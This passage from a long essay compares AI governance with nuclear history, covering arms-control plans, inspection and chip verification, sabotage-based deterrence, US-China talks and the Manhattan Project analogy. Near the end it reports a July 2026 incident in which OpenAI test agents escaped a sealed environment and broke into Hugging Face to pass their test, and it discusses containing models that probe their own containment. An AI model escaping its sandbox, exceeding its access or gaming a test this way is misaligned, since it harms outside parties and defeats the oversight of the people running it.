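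Truman was interested in international control early in the year but had lost interest by the middle of it, around the time of Baruch's speech. Some historians think Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt". Both descriptions are partly true, because the plan began as a serious proposal and became a way to blame Moscow.

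The Soviet plan was no more sincere than the American one. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

Better faith on both sides would probably not have been enough to secure an agreement. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb, and Stalin did not want any foreigners inspecting his country. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement. One historian has speculated that there might have been one if Stalin had died in late 1945.

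Zaidi and Dafoe draw several lessons for AI. A radical plan can become official policy within months if a new technology is frightening enough, but many of its supporters will drop it once it requires them to give something up. Advocates still need hard-headed supporters, who tend to have the power. Secrecy helps whoever controls the information, as it helped Groves, who won arguments by pointing out what his opponents didn't know. Zaidi and Dafoe also recommend looking for officials who are about to retire. Just before he left office, when he had little to lose, Henry Stimson argued for approaching the Soviet Union. They caution that the Baruch Plan is a single case, so people's reasoning may teach more than the outcome.

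The order of steps in an agreement would probably cause as much trouble with AI as it did with the bomb. An agreement that began with a survey of China's data centres, while the United States kept its lead in chips, would give Chinese negotiators the same complaint Wallace made on the Soviet Union's behalf.

### How nuclear inspection came to work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is much weaker than the body the consultants wanted. It owns no mines or enrichment plants and relies mainly on inspection. Most of its work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors in. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate about disarmament.

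*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how nuclear inspections work. A country declares all its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors then measure the material, watch the plants and check that their layout matches the plans. To find undeclared plants, inspectors rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. A separate network of 300 stations detects nuclear tests by listening for explosions and sampling the air.

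The physics of the bomb makes inspection easier. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country needs an enrichment plant or a reactor to make them. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know roughly how much they are looking for. Enrichment plants also leave tiny particles on nearby surfaces, which inspectors can collect by wiping the surfaces with a cloth.

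Baker found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems, though his record would not include undetected violations. Earlier systems did worse. The IAEA at first focused on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors wider powers.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 was too pessimistic about inspection, but it was right about the danger of letting countries own nuclear plants. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built its nuclear facilities, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

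### Counting chips and copying models

Inspectors of AI would find some of the same advantages, but not the most important ones.

| What inspectors rely on | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, which few companies can make |
| Large sites | Enrichment plants and reactors | Data centres, which use enormous amounts of power |
| Traces | Particles, radiation and shock waves | Heat and power use, which do not reveal what a computer is doing |
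| A product that is hard to multiply | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with a model's file can copy it |
| A stable minimum | Physics limits how little material a bomb can use | Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed |

Baker considers only the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips. He concludes that verification could become about as hard as some nuclear inspections that states have accepted, provided that people develop ways to check what chips are doing without revealing business or military secrets, and set up a modest inspection system that governments could expand later. Nuclear inspections grew in this way, as the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

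The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the records on a random sample of chips with the developer's account of the training. If a fraction f of the chips took part in forbidden training and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

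If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre are being used in violation of the rules, checking 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, however large the data centre is. But inspectors can check only the chips they know about, so they would miss a secret data centre, just as the early IAEA missed undeclared plants. They would therefore need to track chips from the factory, which is easier while only a few companies make them.

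In a 2025 report for RAND, a research organisation, Baker and four colleagues described six largely independent ways to check whether countries are complying with an AI agreement. These include security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A country would have to defeat all six to cheat without being caught. Most of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

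Improvements in algorithms are a harder problem. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 440 in three years, so a treaty that allowed anyone to use fewer than 1,000 chips would no longer cover it. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each lower limit would affect more ordinary businesses.

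Finished models are even harder to control, because a large one fits on a hard drive or two. In the consultants' terms, the inputs to a model are a dangerous material like uranium, but the finished model is more like a recipe.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a different objection. Nuclear inspectors measure physical things, and experts on both sides can check the results, but nobody has an equally accepted way to tell whether an AI system will do harm. This is a much stronger objection to a treaty that requires models to be safe than to one that limits how many chips a developer may use. However, the number of chips is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

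### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" eventually. The agency would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect them, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how companies used the models. The three men suggested tracking computing power and energy use.

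António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the next month that he liked the idea but that only governments could set up such a body, and they did not. Britain and the United States created national institutes to test models, mostly by agreement with the companies, and in 2025 the UN set up a scientific panel on AI with no power to inspect anyone. That year Altman told the Senate it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful models. He can consistently oppose licences for today's products and want international inspection of a future superintelligence, but he was no longer putting much pressure on governments to set up that inspection. In February 2026, at a summit in Delhi, he said again that the world might need something like the IAEA.

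Supporters of an AI agency modeled on the IAEA seldom mention that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the leading nuclear powers from mandatory inspections. In the United States and China, the IAEA can inspect only what the governments offer. An AI agency with the same exemption would miss most of the world's largest models, which are built in those two countries.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that states will not trust each other. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who later joined Meta. Like *The Manhattan Trap*, it warns that a state seeking to dominate the others through superintelligence would provoke sabotage. According to Common Dreams, the three expected the sabotage to include attacks on data centres.

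They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which a country that launches a nuclear attack can expect to be destroyed in return. States would begin with spying and move on to secret sabotage, such as bribing an employee to tamper with the training. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies and finally bomb the data centres. The three men thought that knowing this would deter states from seeking dominance.

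The threat is much weaker than the one it is named after. Suppose that dominance would be worth G to a state, that being sabotaged would cost it C, and that its rivals have a chance p of stopping it. An attempt is then worth (1 − p)G − pC on average, which is negative only if

p > G / (G + C)

Nuclear war would destroy the country, so even a small chance of it is frightening. A state that loses a data centre, however, can build another. If dominance is worth nine times as much to that state as the loss, its rivals need more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it to deter it.

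Critics also asked how a state would know when to act. A missile launch is obvious, whereas AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and his co-authors pointed to the stage when AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. David Abecassis of MIRI answered in 2025 that this threshold was too vague and might come too late. Anthropic says its models now do a growing part of its research, but nobody has specified how large that part must be before China should be alarmed.

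Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued the same year that states would have trouble seeing what their rivals were doing. They might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or bomb a harmless project by mistake. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on spies to watch rivals, and AI companies' many employees and imperfect security do make spying easier. But if companies protect their secrets better, as their governments want them to, rivals will see less and may become more nervous.

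The worst danger is escalation, since China or the United States might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that states make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and eventually accept inspections. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics that deterrence was still the best option. Their case is better as a warning against openly seeking dominance than as a plan for keeping the peace, because each of the proposed measures requires some of the trust that deterrence was supposed to replace.

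The closest nuclear precedents for sabotaging a rival's AI project are plans to stop a rival from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. The government never tried it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq moved much of its effort into a secret programme that inspectors later missed. Such sabotage could likewise encourage a state to hide its next AI project.

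### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have chosen to talk, but their talks have so far covered very little. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Xi and Trump agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. In Washington that September, they added a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

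Trump wanted to call the technology "super intelligence" and said Xi seemed to like the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that it was also unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to reveal.

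Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two governments might use the channel if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thought the September summit might already have achieved about as much as relations between the two countries allowed.

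Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

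None of this limits how capable either country's AI may become, and neither side has agreed to inspections. The chip restrictions could make inspections harder in the long run. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. If it succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track most advanced chips through a few suppliers friendly to the United States.

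### An "AI Hiroshima"

The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) doubts that even a disaster would be enough to make governments cooperate properly on AI, though some people expect them to do so only after one. "An AI Hiroshima? We should be so lucky," he writes. He points out that it took 25 years to get from Hiroshima to a working Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though the threat of mutual destruction gave both superpowers a reason to be careful. He sees no equally obvious logic between the United States and China over AI, and he expects the first major disaster to hurt some countries and companies much more than others.

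The history supports him more strongly than he says. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan within a year, but it also persuaded Stalin to start an all-out programme of his own. A disaster that demonstrates how powerful AI is could likewise persuade a country that feels behind to start an all-out AI programme.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 did more for cooperation, though it killed very few people. The same events had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed the test ban. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much smaller scare, and the AI agents involved, the company that made them and their main target were all American.

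## A state weapons project and a commercial general-purpose technology

The US government paid for the atomic bomb, owned it and decided how to use it. Private companies build AI and sell it to almost anyone, and several critics think this difference invalidates the comparison. American officials still often call their AI plans a new Manhattan Project, although most of these plans have little in common with the original.

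### The Manhattan Project's money and people

Ord puts the cost of the American bomb at $1.83 billion through August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. This includes refitting the bombers and training their crews. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of GDP. The total equalled nine days of American war spending, and the country spent almost three times as much on clothing for its forces.

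Most of the money went into factories. Sixty per cent went to Oak Ridge, where enormous plants separated the explosive kind of uranium from the rest, and another 20 per cent went to Hanford, in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium. Los Alamos received only 4 per cent, and all the scientific work together accounted for about 8 per cent. The historian Alex Wellerstein has long argued that popular accounts focus too much on the physicists and too little on the factories.

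The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, nearly one American in every thousand. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so the total was much higher. Ord cites Wellerstein's estimate that about 500,000 people worked on the bomb at some point. Between 6,000 and 10,000 of them were scientists.

Private companies did much of this work. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, partly because people had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. But the government decided what Hanford made, and DuPont could not sell the plutonium to anyone else.

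Roosevelt let only a few officials decide policy. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw wartime research, told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy, which Ord considers a large mistake. Congress voted for most of the money without knowing its purpose. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about the factory at Hanford, and Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman learned what the factory was for only after he became president.

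The people in charge also knew that success meant a working bomb before the war ended. The laboratories carried on after August 1945, but by then Groves had done what the government asked of him.

### AI companies in 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. At that rate, the four companies spend the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's budget about every three weeks. Some of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing, but even half the total would be more than 1 per cent of American GDP, well above the Manhattan Project's share in 1944.

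AI companies get their money from customers, shareholders and lenders. In June 2026 Anthropic filed plans to sell shares to the public, a sale that could value the company at nearly $1 trillion, according to the editors' introduction to Ferguson's *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026). The same week, Trump signed an order asking some companies to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before release. The government owned the Manhattan Project's work, so it never had to ask for access.

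| | Manhattan Project | Leading American AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government | Customers, shareholders and lenders |
| Who decides | The president and a few officials | Chief executives and boards |
| Spending in one year | About 0.4% of GDP (1944) | A little over 2% of GDP (planned by the four largest spenders) |
| Workforce | 125,000 at the peak, mostly building and running plants | Thousands at each company, and many more making chips and building data centres |
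| Secrecy | The whole project was secret | The products are public, but many of the methods are secret |
| Product | A few bombs for one customer | Models for hundreds of millions of users |
| End point | A working bomb before the war ended | None that the companies agree on |

The two efforts are most alike in what they spend money on. In both, a fairly small number of scientists depend on a huge industrial plant. But a data centre can do many jobs, so its owner can rent it out if the AI is disappointing. Oak Ridge's separation plants would have been almost worthless if the bomb had failed.

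### The name in Washington

In 2024 the US-China Commission recommended an AGI programme to Congress. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would receive multiyear contracts, and the Defense Department would give their equipment orders its highest priority. Groves obtained a similarly high priority for the bomb in September 1942, the month from which Ord dates the country's serious commitment to the project.

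The commissioners did not settle who would own an AGI that companies built under a publicly funded programme. Common Dreams quotes Max Tegmark's reply that "an AGI race is a suicide race". Congress has not created such a programme.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had gone further that June in *Situational Awareness*. According to The Free Press, he presented AI as the most important national security challenge since the atomic bomb. He thought it absurd to leave superintelligence to a start-up, writing, "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." He predicted that the government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that researchers from the leading companies would move to a secure site to work on it.

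Of these plans, Aschenbrenner's is the most like the Manhattan Project, because the state would run a secret project with a single goal. In 1942 only the government could have paid for Oak Ridge, but AI companies' spending is already a larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project's was. They would need the government mainly for its authority and security.

Chris Wright, the energy secretary, meant something much looser by "Manhattan Project 2" when he used the phrase in February 2025 at Oak Ridge, where government scientists were trying out AI models with OpenAI staff. That spring his department offered to lease companies land at 16 of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for data centres that the companies would build themselves. The wartime plants at Oak Ridge had belonged to the government, and the army forced about a thousand families off their land in 1942 to build them.

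On social media, the department also called for a new Manhattan Project. ZNetwork's *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* replied that the original was a warning about what happens when the state conscripts science and secrecy weakens democratic institutions. The complaint about secrecy applies to Aschenbrenner's plan, but hardly to renting out land.

On 24 November 2025 Trump created the Genesis Mission by signing Executive Order 14363. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department would combine its supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train AI models on them and use the models to speed up research. Wright had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems for the mission, in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and semiconductors.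 He had 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show that the system worked on at least one of them.

The Genesis Mission is linked to the bomb through the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* points out, include Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Otherwise it bears little resemblance to the bomb project. Trump named no sum of money in the order, and much of the work is "subject to available appropriations", meaning it depends on what Congress agrees to spend. He also asked for plans to work with universities, companies and foreign scientists, and for annual reports on how many student researchers were taking part.

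The Genesis Mission has no single product either. McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials compared its scale with that of both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Apollo is a slightly better match because it was public, but it also had one definite goal. The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, and people will argue about whether it has succeeded, whereas the Trinity test and the Moon landing were clear successes.

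### Private money and public authority

Peggy Noonan writes in Mint that the bomb and AI are "polar opposites" in who started the work. The government started and oversaw the bomb project, and afterwards controlled nuclear technology at home. Private companies started, funded and carried out AI development, with nobody overseeing them on the public's behalf. She adds that the bomb's builders had a world war to end, while no such emergency forces AI companies to hurry. The companies would answer that China is the emergency, though the evidence that China is racing towards AGI is weak.

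Noonan is right about who was in charge, but she overstates how well informed the wartime government was when she writes that it "understood the exact nature of the science". In July 1941 a British committee, code-named MAUD, estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. There was also little public oversight, although the officials did answer to an elected president. A senator who asked about Hanford had to take Stimson's word that he should stop asking.

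An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The War on the Rocks article focuses on this comparison to show the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. Many people are uneasy about both powers. Some members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and in June 2026 Amodei called for the government to be able to stop companies from releasing risky models.

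The comparison fails on how the person in charge can be removed. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. A chief executive answers to investors and a board, and when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned within days. The two powers also differ in speed, since a president's order could kill millions within half an hour, whereas a model does its harm later, through the people who use it. In principle, that leaves time to withdraw a model if the company still controls every copy.

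The economic historian Adam Tooze published his objection in the Financial Times on 2 October 2026 and summarised it the next day. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) says that "political economy" separates AI from the Manhattan Project, meaning who pays for the work and what they want from it. He calls today's world "both darker and more mundane" than one of bomb-makers struggling with their consciences, and he blames greed, risky debt and financial engineering.

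Tooze described the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy, which led to decades of government-funded university research. AI came out of Silicon Valley after the Cold War, when much research funding had moved from the public sector to private companies. Technology companies first paid for it from their large cash reserves. As the cost rose, they turned to Wall Street, which now has a stake in whether AI continues.

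Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that closing down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, but stopping work on AI might well cause one. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) also expects a crash if AI companies' bets on AGI fail. Millions of people who have never worked in AI would therefore lose money if AI development slowed, which gives politicians a reason to keep it going.

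However, the Manhattan Project was also hard to stop. Officials feared having to explain $2 billion of useless factories to Congress, and almost nobody at Los Alamos slowed down when Germany surrendered. The pressure Tooze identifies is different and probably stronger, but the bomb's history shows that a project can continue after its original reason is gone, even without shareholders. He also concedes that private contractors profited from the later arms race and worked hard to keep Washington worried. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, according to a Brookings Institution study he cites.

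Tooze also complains that the comparison is too comforting. He thinks people choose episodes that ended tolerably well, and talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. That is a fair criticism of the Genesis Mission order, in which Trump calls the project instrumental to victory in the war and doesn't mention the people the bombs killed, but not of Tegmark or ZNetwork's writer, who use the same history as a warning. The historian Niall Ferguson also finds the comparison alarming. He calls the contest with China the most dangerous arms race in history because it lacks the doctrine and arms control that eventually steadied the Cold War.

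### A weapon, and a tool that can act

A nuclear bomb has essentially one use. Windows on Theory calls it "purely a device of death". The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions to put out burning gas wells and to create a reservoir, but no country does this today. People use AI to write letters, check computer code, design proteins and cheat at homework, and the same model can do all of these. A government can therefore ban private ownership of nuclear bombs with almost no loss to anyone, but a similar ban on AI would deprive millions of people of something useful.

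A bomb's damage is also easier to recognise. After Hiroshima it was clear that the weapon worked and who had dropped it. If AI gradually made fraud more common or news less reliable, people could argue for years about how much of the change AI had caused.

The greatest difference is that AI agents can do things nobody ordered, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows, while a bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find security weaknesses in software, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to stay in a sealed environment without internet access. War on the Rocks reports that the test involved tens of thousands of agents and that its designers thought the task was impossible.

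According to Common Dreams, about 1,200 agents set up a message board in one of the company's stores of software packages and called themselves a swarm. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided the work among teams. Some of them then found a weakness that let them onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help them pass the test. Nobody had told the agents to do any of this. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker.

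Nuclear custody has failed too. In August 2007 an American air crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody realised the warheads were missing for about a day and a half. The lapse was serious, but the warheads moved only because people moved them. Guards, locks and codes have to protect a bomb from thieves and disobedient crews, but they don't have to stop the bomb itself from trying to escape.

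AI companies can learn a lot from nuclear practice about protecting a model from theft by outsiders, but much less about containing a model that is itself searching for weaknesses in its containment. Of the measures War on the Rocks recommends, only stricter test environments resemble guarding a bomb. The others are later public releases and tight limits on AI that improves itself.

### What Ord thinks carries over

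Toby Ord finished his study in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. He listed several differences between the bomb and new technologies such as AI: the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies might do more of the work than governments. He also hoped there would be no arms race this time. That hope now looks misplaced, but his account of how scientists came to build the bomb does not depend on it. He offered their history as a source of hints about dangers and strategies, not as a forecast.

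Ord's most useful hint concerns leaks. Los Alamos was an isolated laboratory under military guard, yet important ideas reached the Soviet Union about two months to two years after the Americans had them. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied 10,000 typed pages. Ord concludes that a company can't plan to build powerful AI first and make it safe just before the end, because a rival would be too close behind to leave enough time. This argument applies at least as well to companies as to armies, since companies have weaker security and their staff can leave for a competitor.

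A project's success can reveal to rivals that a technology works. Before 1945 a government that funded a bomb programme risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. Hiroshima showed Stalin that a bomb programme could succeed, and ChatGPT may have removed a similar doubt for Google. A company that wants to avoid a race may therefore have to hide what its model can do as well as how it works.

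Ord also found that a few individuals made a large difference. After Briggs filed the MAUD report away, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why the Americans had not replied. He took the results directly to Ernest Lawrence, who pressed Washington to act. Ord thinks individuals may have changed the date of the bomb by a year or more. This counts against the idea that technologies arrive on a fixed schedule whatever individuals do, although a delay of a year or two matters more in a war than it might in peacetime.

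He warns against judging progress by a single measure. Per kilogram, plutonium is about two million times as powerful as the best earlier explosive, so by that measure the bomb was a sudden leap. But an additional Nagasaki-type bomb probably cost more than TNT with the same explosive power. People who disagree about whether AI is advancing suddenly or gradually may likewise be looking at different measures, such as its best result on a hard problem and its cost for an ordinary task.

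### Electricity, "normal technology" and recombinant DNA

Electricity is the most popular alternative to the bomb as an analogy for AI. It fits the commercial side of AI much better, because companies sold it widely and it changed almost every industry. But the change was slow. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories gained little for decades after the first power stations opened in the early 1880s. Owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories to suit the new system.

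Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, built on this history in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people will remain in control of AI, and that it will take decades to spread because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, useful products and the widespread adoption of those products, and a leap in methods can take a long time to affect adoption.

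Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, except for military AI. They prefer a comparison with nuclear power for accidents with ordinary AI products. Countries that raced to build nuclear weapons did not race to build unsafe power stations, because an accident would hurt the country that had it and public opposition held the industry back. They expect similar pressures to restrain careless AI companies.

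The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this view. The agents harmed an outside company during a test, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary security failure, which better controls would have prevented. How well the comparison with electricity holds depends on whether such controls keep up as the models improve. We can't learn that from the history of electricity, because generators don't find ways around their controls.

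Recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, is a less familiar comparison but in some ways a closer one. The biologists who had paused their experiments worked out their rules at a meeting of about 140 people at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They matched the precautions to the danger, so riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

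A bacterium, like an AI agent but unlike a bomb, might escape the laboratory and multiply without anyone's help. The research was also useful for medicine and industry, so the biologists wanted to contain it rather than ban it. They had a great advantage over AI's critics because the US government paid for most of the research and made its safety rules a condition of the funding. AI companies have their own money, which brings the argument back to Noonan and Tooze.

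### Whether the choice of analogy matters

In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 ways of describing AI in his review, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. They include a brain, a demon and a search for hidden human labour behind the machine. He lists the comparison with nuclear weapons under strategic assets and says it directs attention to geopolitics, races between states and the spread of the technology. The comparison with electricity directs attention to wide use, industrial change and inequality. Two people who agree on every fact about AI may therefore want different ministries to deal with it if they use different analogies.

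Maas thinks an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. That is too generous for arguments that use an analogy to predict something, since the prediction can be false. But his rule makes sense for analogies that only suggest what to look at, and many of the 55 analogies do no more than that.

He gives examples in which the choice of analogy appears to have affected policy. The American armed forces spoke of "cyberspace" as another domain of war, like land or sea, which supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command. In American law, a company has more protection if a court compares its chatbot to a search engine, which finds what others have written, than if the court treats the chatbot as an author. The second example is stronger evidence because judges have to reason from earlier cases, whereas the armed forces might have wanted a new command whatever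 they called the internet.

Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a "beast" and others that it was a "virus". About 71 per cent of the "beast" group suggested tougher law enforcement, compared with 54 per cent of the "virus" group. The metaphor therefore affected how many people suggested enforcement, though most did in both groups. Gerard Steen and two colleagues ran similar experiments in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor.

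An older experiment is closer to the case of the bomb because it used historical analogies. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich described an imaginary threat to a small country and asked students what the United States should do. He added irrelevant details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars or in small boats. The students reminded of the Second World War favoured stronger intervention than those reminded of Vietnam. A writer for the Rockefeller Foundation draws a similar warning from real decisions about Vietnam, a conflict that differed from the earlier crises at Munich and in Korea. The writer applies this warning to phrases such as "an FDA for AI".

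There is less evidence about AI itself. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from Americans over a year, in more than 12,000 responses. The metaphors helped predict how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. But someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief, so this does not show that the metaphor came first. Research on the subject is growing quickly, and Making Science Public (2025), a blog on the language of science, counts dozens of papers in little over a year. None of the experiments described here tested how people respond to hearing AI compared with the Manhattan Project.

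American officials have given the name "Manhattan Project" to a proposed crash programme for AGI, an offer of federal land and a computing platform for scientists. If the comparison had shaped these plans, they would probably have more in common with the original project and with one another. This suggests that officials often choose the policy first and the name afterwards.

The name may have more influence on how people receive objections to a plan. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that talk of an arms race makes any limit on those companies look unpatriotic, like blocking the Manhattan Project. DuPont benefited from that patriotism in 1942, but it had to accept a one-dollar fee and build what the government told it to.
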